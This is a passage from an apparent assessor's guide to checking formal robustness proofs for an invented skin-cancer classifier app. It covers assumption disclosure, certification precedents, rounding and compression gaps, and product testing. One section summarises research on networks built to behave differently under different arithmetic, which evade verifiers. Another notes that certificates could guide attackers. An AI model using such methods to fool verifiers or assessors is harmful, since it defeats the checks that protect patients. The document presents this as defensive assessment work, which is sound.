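- Tool assumptions are that the verifier, the random-number generator and the software libraries work as the company thinks they do. Suppose a programmer enters the noise as a variance of 0.25, but the library reads 0.25 as the standard deviation. The noise then has half the intended spread, and every reported radius is twice the true one.
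- Hardware assumptions are that the phone's chip gives the same results as the company's server and that its memory works.
- Attacker assumptions set out what an attacker can reach, how much they can change and what they know.
- Conditions of use cover the camera, the lamp, the patients and the doctor's training.

Some assumptions fit under two headings, and listing them under either one is enough. The company's engineers can check most of the technical assumptions themselves. Assumptions about attackers and conditions of use are usually the hardest to justify because they depend on people outside the company.

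### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has had rules for disclosing assumptions since 2011, when RTCA published its *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, usually called DO-333. The supplement lets an applicant, the company seeking software approval, replace some tests with formal proofs. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described it in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010) while helping to draft it. The applicant must show that its notation has one precise mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of its method, and describe and justify every assumption. Their examples are assumptions about the target computer and the range of the data.

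They also want a review of whether the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the plain-language requirement, meaning at least as strict. If the app must withstand tampering in a surgery, and the theorem is about unrounded images that the app never uses, the theorem fails that review.

According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells verification tools, the applicant typically documents the theory behind its tool in the certification plan and submits it to the authority early. Rejecting an assumption at that point saves everybody a lot of work. A notified body could similarly ask the provider for a page of proposed assumptions before the provider starts computing certificates.

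If a tool replaces a human check and nobody verifies its output, the applicant must qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for the job. AdaCore stresses that a qualification holds only for one project and one purpose. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a provider's statement that an aircraft manufacturer has already qualified the same verifier.

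*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how two manufacturers used such proofs. A typical assumption is the range of values a sensor can produce, which engineers must know, understand and justify. Airbus replaced some tests with proofs on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350, and verified every assumption the proofs needed.

Dassault-Aviation went further in experiments on flight control software for its business jets. The software depended on a few hundred conditions, mostly limits on the values passed to library functions, which engineers used to justify by hand. In the experiments, one automatic analysis proved about 85 per cent of them and a second method handled the rest. The skin company could similarly remove the need for its rounding assumption by including the rounding step in the classifier it certifies.

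### Security evaluations and the rules for Coq

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as chips. Slides from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, list its levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). Formal models first appear near the top of the scale. CLEARSY, a company that builds such models for chip makers, mentions current work at EAL6 and above in its article *Common Criteria standard* (2026).

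Some developers write these proofs in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant similar to Lean. ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), written with the research institute Inria, sets separate rules for developers and for the evaluators who check their work. The rules were meant to make the proofs easier to read and evaluate, according to *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020).

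Developers must state which version of Coq they used, hand over all third-party libraries and list their logical axioms. They may use only the axioms in Coq's standard library and may not leave gaps in a proof. Evaluators check the version against a list of known critical bugs and run a command that shows which unproved statements the main theorems rely on. They also run a separate checker on the compiled files. The work on that model fails if the checker finds an inconsistency, and evaluators must note in their report if the checker never finishes.

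ANSSI distinguishes axioms (logical principles that Coq can't prove) from hypotheses (statements about the parts of the surroundings that the developer has chosen not to model). An assessor of AI will mostly care about the hypotheses. Developers have to show that their hypotheses don't contradict each other by giving at least one example, however simple, that satisfies them all.

Suppose the skin company assumes in its file that every colour value lies between 0 and 1, and also, in a line left over from an older version with a scale of 0 to 255, that the average value is at least 40. No photograph meets both conditions, so any theorem about all photographs that do is true, even if its conclusion is that the classifier never misses a melanoma. Under the French rule, the company would have to produce one photograph that meets both conditions, and it would find the mistake within minutes.

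A company can follow the rule without showing that its hypotheses are true. ANSSI writes that the example need not resemble the product, so a plain grey square could satisfy every condition in the company's file. Somebody still has to check whether doctors' photographs satisfy them.

### Railway signalling

Railways are among the well-known successes of formal methods, as ter Beek and colleagues note in a survey of industrial uses. An AI assessor can mainly borrow their way of passing assumptions on to users. Under the European signalling standard EN 50129, the applicant writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and an independent assessor examines it. The safety case must list the "safety-related application conditions", the rules that anyone who installs, runs or maintains the system must follow.

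For example, a proof that two trains can never receive conflicting routes may assume that the track equipment detects every train. Heavy rust on the rails can prevent that, so the maintenance crew, who will never read the proof, must keep the rails clean for it to apply. The equivalent for the skin classifier would be a rule about which lamp a surgery must use.

### EASA's work on machine learning

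These practices were developed for software written line by line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out how to extend them to trained networks. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for evidence that a model is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain (the range of conditions its developers designed it for), including rare and extreme cases (Christensen and colleagues).

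"Robustness" means something different in aviation than in the AI Act. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a slide deck from the aerospace company Collins, defines stability in terms of small disturbances around known data points, and robustness in terms of inputs near the edge of the design domain. Under these definitions, the skin company's certificates would count as evidence of stability. An assessor who borrows a checklist from aviation should check how it defines its terms before relying on its headings.

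In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and Collins also report that formal methods can help to assess a neural network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate for maintenance. EASA and Collins found that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models.

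Cofer thought in 2023 that simple networks could qualify even for critical functions if they had a few sensor inputs with known minimum and maximum values, and he explicitly excluded images. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, but images are still difficult, partly because it is hard to write the assumption down in a form that can be checked. "The temperature is between −40 and 60 degrees" is easy to check, while "the image is a normal photograph of a skin lesion" is very hard to check, though both are easy to state.

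A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing an industry standard, AS6983. In Cofer's outline of the draft, the last step requires the applicant to show that the software keeps the trained model's properties when it runs on the target hardware. Christensen and colleagues described the standard as still forthcoming in August 2026. EASA launched a research project on representative data and robust models in 2022, and the project's findings support its rulemaking on AI. In 2025 it published a proposed rule on trustworthy AI. The proposal isn't binding, so an assessor should check whether EASA has adopted a final text before citing it.

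*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that few had validated their methods in the real world. With so little practical experience to draw on, an assessor can't accept an assumption on the grounds that it has usually held before.

### seL4's public list

The best public example of disclosure comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls everything else on a computer. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. They list what they did not prove on a short web page, *What the Proofs Assume*.

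The list has seven entries, including about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. The developers consider two further assumptions, about the logic itself and the program that checked the proof, very unlikely to fail. For most entries, the page explains what the assumption means in practice. For example, hardware "works correctly" if nobody has tampered with it and it runs within its operating conditions.

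Two entries are unusually frank. One part of the proof, about memory, depends on the developers having thought of all the necessary conditions, and according to the page, readers "have to trust us" on this. Another proof, that secrets don't leak, assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information could escape. The page follows this assumption with "We know this not to be the case", because the model omits timing leaks. The proof is still useful for the routes in the model.

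The short list can be trusted partly because readers can check it against a longer one. In *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the project's forum, contributors explain that every piece of C code in the kernel either has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs. They also name the files that state the assumptions formally, so a sceptic can compare them with the web page. The seL4 project also warns that not every proved property is available on every platform, and that users may expect properties of the kernel that nobody has proved.

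seL4's list doesn't systematically record who checked each assumption or how a user would find out that one had failed. A small team of experts writing for other experts may not need that. A notified body does.

### A disclosure table

The format below combines these practices. It is this report's own, and no law or standard prescribes it. Each assumption has one row, with answers to five questions. The entries are for the invented skin company.

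| What is assumed | Why the company believes it | Who checked it | What happens if it fails | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier receives the resized photograph without rounding | The test script doesn't round | Nobody has checked the app | Rounding uses up about 0.44 of the 0.5 radius | Compare the values in the app with those in the script |
| The product uses the weights and majority vote of version 2.3 | The hash of the weights matches | The head of testing | The certificates are about a different classifier | The app checks the hash whenever it starts |
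| The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 | The settings file gives that number | A company statistician measured a million samples | If it is really 0.25, every radius is half the reported one | Measure the noise again in the assessor's own run |
| An attacker can't predict the product's noise | The app draws new noise for each photograph | An outside security tester, on version 2.2 | An attacker could design a change that fools those particular noisy copies | Hardly at all in use, so someone must inspect the code after each update |
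| Photographs from surgeries resemble the 500 test photographs | Both are close-ups of skin. Known to be partly false, because many doctors use other lamps | A dermatologist compared 50 | The 62 per cent may not apply in surgeries | More abstentions, or melanomas found later in patients whom the app labelled "benign" |

An assessor can learn a lot from this table without any mathematics. Nobody has checked the first assumption, and it is false. In the second row, the hash covers the weights but not the majority vote, so the reason given supports only half of the assumption. The security tester in the fourth row looked at an older version. The last row is the most worrying for patients, and the company deserves some credit for admitting that the assumption is partly false.

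A complete table would also need rows for arithmetic and hardware. "Nobody" should be an acceptable entry in a first draft, because if an assessor treats it as a failure, companies will write "the development team" instead. In the final version, "nobody" should not remain beside any assumption that would void the claim if it were false. The company and the assessor have to agree on a test of the actual product for each of those assumptions.

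### What can stay confidential

A company might object that its assumptions are trade secrets. It can keep much from the public, including its weights, its source code and the names of the two hospitals, but it can't withhold the assumptions from the assessor. They are part of the claim, and without them the assessor can't tell what the company has proved.

The assessor needs the full table of assumptions, the formal statement with every definition it uses, and the names, versions and settings of the tools. ANSSI's rule that developers hand over their libraries is a good model, because a library that the company didn't write can contain assumptions. Access to the model's weights is a separate legal question. Notified bodies have a duty of confidentiality, so companies have less reason to black out rows of the table.

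When secrecy protects the product, the company can usually publish the assumption and withhold the details. For example, it can state that the attacker must be unable to predict the noise, but not explain how the app generates it. If the table reveals a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, the company can reasonably tell the assessor immediately and the public after the fix.

Deployers, the surgeries and clinics that use the product, need a much shorter version. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. For the skin classifier, three sentences might do:

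- The protection covers small changes to the image file, not poor lighting or blur.
- We tested the app on photographs from two hospitals, and it may do worse with other lamps.
- If the app gives no answer, treat the lesion as unassessed and not as benign.

A doctor can act on each of these. Doctors can do nothing about the noise generator, so that row doesn't belong in their instructions.

### Will anybody read the list?

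Long lists of caveats tend to go unread, so a company could hide an awkward assumption by listing it among 80 harmless ones.

seL4's developers see their list as a way to save readers work. An expert who wants to trust the system can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code, and seL4 describes the list as the place where manual checking can focus. I​t works partly because it has only seven entries. A provider's lawyers, who worry more about leaving something out, might well write a longer one.

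An assessor can counter padding by asking for the rows in order of importance, starting with assumptions that could plausibly fail and would void the claim if they did. Five to ten of these fit on the first page, and the assumption that mathematics is consistent can go in an annex. Assumptions that the proof never uses should be left out. In a Coq or Lean proof, the command that lists unproved statements makes unused assumptions easy to spot. The assessor should also record what they did about each row on the first page, which is hard to do without reading the row.

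Demanding too much could also discourage providers from using proofs, which are optional under the AI Act. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, wrote that no certification project had acknowledged using DO-333 in the five years since its adoption. He blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it rather than the paperwork itself. His employer, AdaCore, sells a tool for this purpose, but his explanation is plausible because Airbus had been using proofs for years under the older, vaguer rules.

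If he is right, worked examples would help more than shorter lists. NASA commissioned such examples for aviation. *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, applies three kinds of formal method to the same flight guidance system and shows what evidence each one produces. Notified bodies could publish two or three completed disclosure tables for invented products, including one they would reject.

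## Checking whether the proof applies to the deployed system

A disclosure table lists the conditions the skin app must meet for the proof to apply. Somebody then has to examine the app to check that it meets them. Otherwise, a proof about an idealised model can be mistaken for evidence about a product. This happened with a British microprocessor in the 1980s and led to a lawsuit.

### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

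Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for systems in which a computer fault could kill people. They described the chip at four levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to the logic gates, and wanted to prove that the lowest level correctly implemented the highest. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that VIPER went on sale while part of the proof was unfinished. A 1988 advertisement nevertheless promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification.

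NASA commissioned a review of the evidence. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found a different kind of support for each link:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Designers' intentions to top-level specification | Human judgement. The specification left out memory timeouts and never mentioned signed numbers |
| Top-level specification to second description | A finished, machine-checked proof |
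| Top-level specification to block diagram | An unfinished proof |
| Block diagram to logic gates | More than 6,000 simulated test patterns, with no proof that they covered every case |
| Logic gates to physical chip | Tests, and manufacture by more than one process |

*A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) describes the finished proof, which took six months and more than a million steps. The proof exposed mistakes in the second description that an earlier proof by hand had missed. For example, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. But the researchers had written that description only to help with the proof, and the chip's design didn't depend on it. The mistakes therefore weren't in the chip, and the only finished proof wasn't evidence that the chip was correct.

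Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Cohn had warned in 1988 that people might cause a catastrophe if they took such claims to mean the design couldn't fail. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) passed on a press report that an Australian company building a railway-crossing system around the chip was threatening to sue. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER tools under licence, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the trial.

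In May 1991, the ministry told Parliament that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design and that no other microprocessor on the market had been so rigorously documented and tested (Hansard, 1991). It may well have been right, and MacKenzie also reports that no bug had turned up. VIPER was probably a good chip, but it was described misleadingly, and customers who needed a proof had still not received one.

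An assessor can ask the skin company for a table like VIPER's, with a row for each link between the theorem and the app on a doctor's phone. The company should write "proved" only in rows where it has a finished proof.

### Bugs around a finished proof

Even when developers finish a proof, bugs can remain in the code around it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

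- 11 were in the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other programs.
- 3 were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.
- 2 were in the specifications.

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The proofs evidently worked for the parts they covered.

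The bugs outside those parts were often simple. One server was written as if a single read from the network would always return a complete request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash it. Another accepted the same message twice, which let old data overwrite new data. The parts that contained the bugs typically had a few hundred lines of code, so they were quick to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test them, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

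The three research prototypes suggest that the first places to look in the skin app are the code that passes the photograph to the classifier and the code that turns scores into a word on the screen. Three prototypes are too few to predict how many bugs a medical app will have.

### Camera and preprocessing

The proof covers a model that takes a list of 150,528 numbers as input. To produce that list, the phone first adjusts the picture's exposure and colours, reduces noise, sharpens it and usually compresses it. The app then crops the picture and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. The company's test script skips most of these steps because the 500 test photographs are already processed.

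A difference in how a photograph is shrunk can be enough to take it outside the certified radius. Suppose the script and the app use different methods, and their colour values typically differ by two grey levels. The Euclidean distance between the two versions is then 2/255 × √150,528, or about 3.0. This is about six times the certified radius of 0.5, so a certificate for the script's version doesn't cover the app's version.

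The company can fix this fairly easily by having the app save the exact numbers that reach the classifier and computing the certificates from those numbers. This also avoids losing 0.44 of the radius to rounding.

The company also has to say at what stage an attacker could change the image. If the app averages each block of 10 by 10 pixels into one, a change of Euclidean size 5 in the full photograph shrinks to at most 0.5. The certificate then protects against changes to the original file that are larger than its radius. But if the app keeps one pixel from each block, an attacker can alter only those pixels, and the change doesn't shrink. Sharpening can make a change larger.

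A far cruder preprocessing mistake is to swap red and blue. Image libraries don't all store colours in the same order, so a programmer who mixes them up will give the classifier pictures of blue skin. The certificates would still be correct for the photographs with normal colours. A developer would probably notice the mistake within a day if they ran the whole app, but could miss it for months if they only tested the classifier on its own.

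### Compression to 8-bit numbers

Developers often compress a network before putting it on a phone so that it needs less memory and runs faster. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes how they replace real numbers with integers, using a scale and an offset. With a scale of 0.004 and no offset, a weight of 0.123 becomes the integer 31, which stands for 0.124. If the resulting integer is too large for the available bits, the software uses the nearest one that fits.

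The errors are small, but a network can have millions of them, and they can be large compared with the weights. In the cat-and-dog classifier, all 30,000 weights have size 0.001. With a scale of 0.004, they all round to 0, and the classifier gives every photograph the same label. It is perfectly robust, because no change to a photograph can change its label, but it is useless as a classifier. A competent engineer would choose a finer scale, but the example shows why a proof about the original weights doesn't automatically apply to the compressed ones.

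*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that verification methods for standard networks are not sound for compressed ones. It also shows that compressed networks are harder to verify in theory, so a company that proved a claim about its original network may be unable to prove it for the compressed version it deploys.

The alternative is to keep the original proof and calculate a limit on how far the two versions can differ. *QEBVerif* (2022) does this for all inputs in a region. Its experiments also suggest that networks with fewer bits are less robust, but the paper presents this only as a suspicion, based on small sets of tests.

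### Rounding and the order of operations

Even without compression, a chip has to round the numbers it computes. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines the results can vary from one run to the next. The same weights and photograph can therefore produce slightly different scores.

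Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use between layers. When its input rises, its output never falls in exact arithmetic but sometimes falls in 32-bit arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can make a verifier's claim false. They took 64 images that a verifier had declared robust and adjusted the brightness of each until the claim only just held. They then ran the networks using five standard methods of calculation. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found a changed image within the proved limit that received a different label. The fastest method, which also makes the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the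 82.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports attacks that defeated robustness guarantees using unadjusted test images. For an ordinary small network that reads handwritten digits, a verifier wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 cases, or about 16 per cent. Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly approved 2.6 per cent of cases on a tiny network. With randomized smoothing, the attack succeeded for up to 21 per cent of images, although the method was supposed to allow an error probability of only 0.1 per cent.

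These percentages make the problem look bigger than it is for the skin app. For the two verifiers, Jin and colleagues searched for a change that flipped the answer, then ran the verifier at exactly that distance, so every case lay at the edge of where the robustness claim was true. The skin company chose its radius of 0.5 in advance, and few photographs will have their true limit within a rounding error of it. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances for these networks with ordinary rounded arithmetic. When they switched to a strict measurement for simple linear classifiers, the highest success rate fell from 23 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

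A provider that claims a mathematical guarantee should account for rounding, even if a doctor wouldn't care whether the true radius is 0.5 or 0.4999999. Subtracting a little from the radius isn't a reliable way to do this. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which even subtracting 0.1 wasn't enough. They instead calculate with intervals that always contain the exact result and report the lower end. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

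The most worrying result concerns networks built to deceive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes five digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. With the same weights, one classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between the same two accuracies on a graphics chip depending on whether the software processed one image at a time or ten. Each of the ten verifier set-ups tested failed to detect the problem in at least two of the five networks.

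An honest company's network is very unlikely to do this by accident. The risk is greater if the company downloaded the network from a stranger and adapted it, or if the company wants to deceive the assessor. In either case, an assessor who checks only the weights and the verifier's output could approve a product that gets nearly every answer wrong.

Szász and colleagues also explain when a proof can cover the chip's real arithmetic. The chip must calculate in the same order every time, and the verifier must use that order and the same precision and rounding rules. The researchers know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies. Jia and Rinard want verifiers to come with a statement of the implementations for which their results hold. An assessor can ask the skin company which implementations its proof covers. If the company answers "any phone", it has probably not considered how arithmetic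 differs between phones.

Compressing a network to 8-bit whole numbers can make rounding less of a concern, because sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order as long as no sum gets too large to store. The company has to prove its claim about the 8-bit network to get this benefit, and it still has to check any steps that use ordinary decimals.

### When a proved margin survives

A company that knows how far the product's scores can differ from the proved model's can work out whether the proof carries over. Suppose each score differs by at most d. In the worst case, the winning score is lower by d and the runner-up is higher by d, so the margin shrinks by 2d:

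margin in the product ≥ proved margin − 2d

If the company has proved a margin of at least 0.4, a difference of d = 0.05 leaves a margin of at least 0.3, and the answer stays the same. With d = 0.25, the formula gives −0.1, so this proof can't show that the product is robust, although it may still be.

The limit d has to hold for every input in the perturbation set, so measuring the difference on the test photographs isn't enough. In the small network with two inputs, the scores are h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2), and the margin stays at 0.4 or more when each input moves by up to 0.2 from (0.6, 0.4). Suppose the compressed version can't store a number above 1. At the test input, h2 is exactly 1, so the two versions agree and the measured difference is 0. But at (0.8, 0.6), h2 should be 1.4 and the compressed version gives 1. The true d is therefore 0.4, and the formula gives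 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

Working through the cases shows that the compressed network is safe. Its margin also stays at 0.4 or more, because only one of the two scores changes, whereas the formula allows for the worst case in both. But the company would need this extra calculation to know that, since perfect agreement at the test input does not establish it.

Most verifiers report only that the margin stays above 0, not how large it is. So if d is 0.05, the company has to run the verifier again and prove that the margin stays above 0.1. Suppose 215 of the 240 photographs in the skin company's appendix pass this stricter test. The company can then claim robustness on those 215 for the app, and it should report the other 25 as proved for the original model only.

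Differences in the input reduce the radius instead of the margin, as the rounding of colour values did.

The company needs a calculation to establish d, such as the one in *QEBVerif* for compression. If it has only run both versions many times and noted the largest difference, it has an estimate that the next photograph could exceed. The estimate is still useful, but the company should describe the result as proved for the model and tested for the app. For the majority vote in the main claim, it is easier to count the votes with the compressed network on the phone, which the company can do because the smoothing theorem works for any network.

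### From the scores to the doctor's decision

Other code turns the network's scores into a label. If a new version of the network lists "suspicious" before "benign" and the app still uses the old order, the app will swap the two labels on every photograph, even though every certificate remains mathematically correct. The app might also load an older model when the phone is short of memory, or skip the majority vote to save battery. The assessor should ask for a list of every code path that can display a label, and check that the proof covers each one.

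The doctor can also weaken the protection, even though the classifier is as robust as before. Suppose the app labels a particular melanoma "suspicious" in 90 per cent of photographs. A doctor who doubts that result takes up to two more photographs and accepts the first "benign". If errors in the three photographs are independent, the chance of missing the melanoma rises from 10 to about 27 per cent. In practice, the increase would be smaller because photographs of the same mole tend to produce the same errors.

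A robustness proof can't fix this, but the app can keep the earlier result on the screen when the doctor takes another photograph. The assessor should watch a few doctors use the app, which takes an afternoon and may reveal habits that nobody at the company has thought of.

### Comparing the files

The assessor takes the app that doctors download, rather than a copy from the company's engineers, and compares the hash of its weights file with the hash of the file used in the proof. The hashes match if the files are identical. If they differ because the company has compressed the network, the company has to supply the conversion program and its settings, so that the assessor can convert the weights used in the proof and compare the result with the file in the app. A mismatch at this stage can have a harmless cause, such as a date that the program writes into the file, but the company has to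 find the cause and show that it is harmless.

The assessor may need to check several conversions. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that developers usually export a trained network to an exchange format and give that copy to the verifier, and that each step can change what the network computes. It instead uses one shared description of the network for both running and verifying it. Few products are built that way yet, so the assessor should ask which file the verifier read and how the company made it.

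The comparison should also include the preprocessing code, the label list and the versions of the mathematical libraries. Even a perfect match isn't enough, because the deceptive classifiers that Szász and colleagues built changed their behaviour while the weights stayed the same.

### Running the model and the product side by side

The assessor next runs the same photographs through the model covered by the proof on the company's server and through the app on real phones, and compares the scores. The company may need to supply a version of the app that records the scores, in which case the assessor should confirm that this version gives the same labels as the public one.

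The phones should include the oldest and newest models the company supports. The photographs should include some changed images from the perturbation set, especially those with the smallest margins, because a small difference is most likely to change the answer for those images. Separate runs with new photographs can show whether the camera and preprocessing behave as the company assumes.

Different chips can't be expected to agree exactly. *TAO* (2025) proposes checking a network's calculation within tolerances set separately for each type of operation, based on rounding theory and measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the method can trace the dispute to a single operation. A simpler test is usually enough for the skin app. The company states d beforehand, and the assessor checks whether any score differs by more than d.

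A single larger difference shows that the company's d is wrong. If 300 randomly chosen photographs all stay within the limit, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar photographs would exceed it. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but not about an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

### Attacking the whole product

To look for those exceptions, a tester attacks the app on photographs that have a certificate, keeping every change inside the certified radius. The attack has to run on the phone or on an exact copy of its software and arithmetic, because an attack on only the original model can miss every problem that compression or rounding introduced.

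The tester also has to measure the change at the point where the certificate applies. If the certificate covers the numbers that reach the classifier, the tester records those numbers for the original and altered photographs and calculates the distance between them. If the tester compares the files instead, the company can reasonably object that a small change became a large one when the app sharpened the photograph.

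The claim in the appendix is easy to test because it allows each colour value to change by one grey level, which an ordinary image file can store. The tester can save an altered 224 by 224 image without lossy compression, open it in the app, and use the recorded numbers to check whether the app has altered it again.

If a change inside the limit flips the label of a "verified" photograph, either the proof is wrong or it doesn't apply to the app. Running the same altered image through the proved model usually shows which. If the label flips there too, the assessor should recheck the verifier. If it doesn't, the fault lies somewhere between the proved model and the app, and the proof shouldn't count as evidence until the company has found the fault. When the label comes from a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, the tester has to repeat the run with new noise, because the vote can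 occasionally be wrong by chance without disproving the certificate.

The test is worth running even if no attack succeeds, because it is the only check that could expose a mistake anywhere between the image file and the screen, including one that nobody thought to list in the disclosure table.

### When an update voids the proof

The company and the assessor should agree before approval on what happens to the proof after each kind of update. This is one possible rule for the skin app:

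| Change | Effect on the proof | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the help menu | None, if the files for the classifier are unchanged | Compare the hashes |
| New phone or mathematical library | Scores may shift slightly | Check that d still holds and repeat the side-by-side runs |
| New compression settings | Scores may shift a lot | Calculate d again or produce a new proof |
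| New cropping or resizing | The classifier receives different numbers | Recompute the certificates from the app's new inputs |
| New threshold for "suspicious" | The proved margin belongs to a different decision | Run the verifier again with the new threshold |
| Retrained weights | The proof is about another model | Produce a new proof |

The company doesn't control every update. A phone maker can change how the camera sharpens pictures, or replace the library that does the arithmetic, without telling medical app makers. The app can detect some of these changes by scoring 20 stored photographs whenever the phone's software changes and comparing the results with saved scores. If any score differs by more than d, the app should alert the company and stop giving results until someone has investigated. Stored photographs can't reveal a change in the camera, so the company also has to photograph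 a printed test card with each new version of the phone's software.

If a proof no longer applies to the deployed system, the approval certificate can remain valid if the other evidence is strong enough. But the company has to stop claiming the guarantee, and an assessor who relied on it has to decide whether the remaining evidence is sufficient.

Point 4.7 of Annex VII requires providers to report changes to biometric systems that a notified body has approved. The European Commission's text covers changes the provider discovers as well as those it plans, so a phone maker's update could count. New weights that void the main evidence on deliberate manipulation should normally count as a reportable change.

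The skin app follows medical device law instead, which has its own rules on when the notified body must review a change. Neither set of rules was written with robustness proofs in mind, so the company can add the agreed table to its change procedure, where an auditor can check that the engineers follow it. During a later audit, the notified body can buy a phone in a shop, install the current app and repeat the side-by-side runs.

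## Reaching and recording the decision

By this point the assessor knows which claim about the skin classifier is true and how much of it applies to the app. The decision to approve the app depends on far more than that. The quality of the proof doesn't show whether the app is good or bad, since even an app with a flawless proof could miss half of all melanomas.

### What else robustness requires

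Buscemi and colleagues break the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 48 smaller requirements and link them to 66 activities for checking them. Seven of these activities concern technical robustness. Two are what they call controls, meaning safeguards in how a company builds and runs its system, and the rest are tests. For the skin app, they might look like this:

| Activity | Example for the skin app | What the robustness certificates add |
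|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Blurred, dark and badly cropped photographs | Nothing |
| Drift detection | Watching for new phones and a different mix of patients | Nothing |
| Fault injection | Corrupting a file while the app is running | Nothing |
| Fail-over (control) | A backup if the classifier doesn't load | Nothing |
| Red teaming | Testers try to make the app miss a melanoma by any route | Evidence about small changes to the image file |
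| Human fallback (control) | A dermatologist sees the patient if the app has no answer | Nothing |
| Calibration | Checking that about 80 of 100 lesions with a risk score of 80 per cent are melanomas | Nothing |

A proof fits in the mapping's part on technical documentation, where Buscemi and colleagues ask for robustness evidence that an assessor can trace to the system's requirements, risks and intended purpose. They list the ISO/IEC 24029 series among the references. The skin company should therefore link its certificates to a named risk in its risk file, such as somebody altering a photograph before it reaches the classifier. If the file has no such risk, the company has proved something that its own risk analysis doesn't require.

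Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system that Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The robustness evidence includes runs under heavy simulated traffic, artificial attacks, and a rule that a person checks low-confidence detections, but no proof or radius. Some entries are instructions rather than results, such as one to make sure the system has a fallback mode. An assessor who borrows the format should add a column for what the company has done.

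The notified body can find out how much the certificates matter by reading the skin company's file without them and seeing which conclusions change. It would want more attack tests with small changes to the image file, but its conclusions about accuracy, lighting, training data and monitoring would stay the same. The certificates are therefore worth roughly as much as the attack tests they replace, or somewhat more, because they also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

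### How much a proof should count

Levy and Perl argue for giving mathematical evidence a lot of weight. Much of what companies submit under the Act describes a process, such as who oversees the system and which logs they keep. A company's system can miss melanomas for years without contradicting the company's statement that it reviews robustness every quarter. A statistical certificate, by contrast, gives a failure rate for a stated range of changes, so anyone can repeat the test and confirm or refute it. The skin company's claim about a certified photograph can likewise be refuted by finding a change inside the radius that reliably flips the photograph's label.

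An assessor can use Levy and Perl's idea of fixing the target in advance. Before the company computes anything, the assessor can agree on the radius and the minimum share of melanomas that must reach it.

Cullen and colleagues suspect that certificates provide "more security theater than actual security", partly because they cover only one kind of attack. An attacker who can't fool the app with a slight alteration can rotate the photograph, steal the model or plant a weakness during training. They can also spread a change differently, for example by making the whole photograph one grey level brighter, which the company's radius doesn't cover.

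They add that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search. They think only people with trusted access to the model should see the certificates. The skin company should give the assessor the radius for each photograph but shouldn't display radii in the app.

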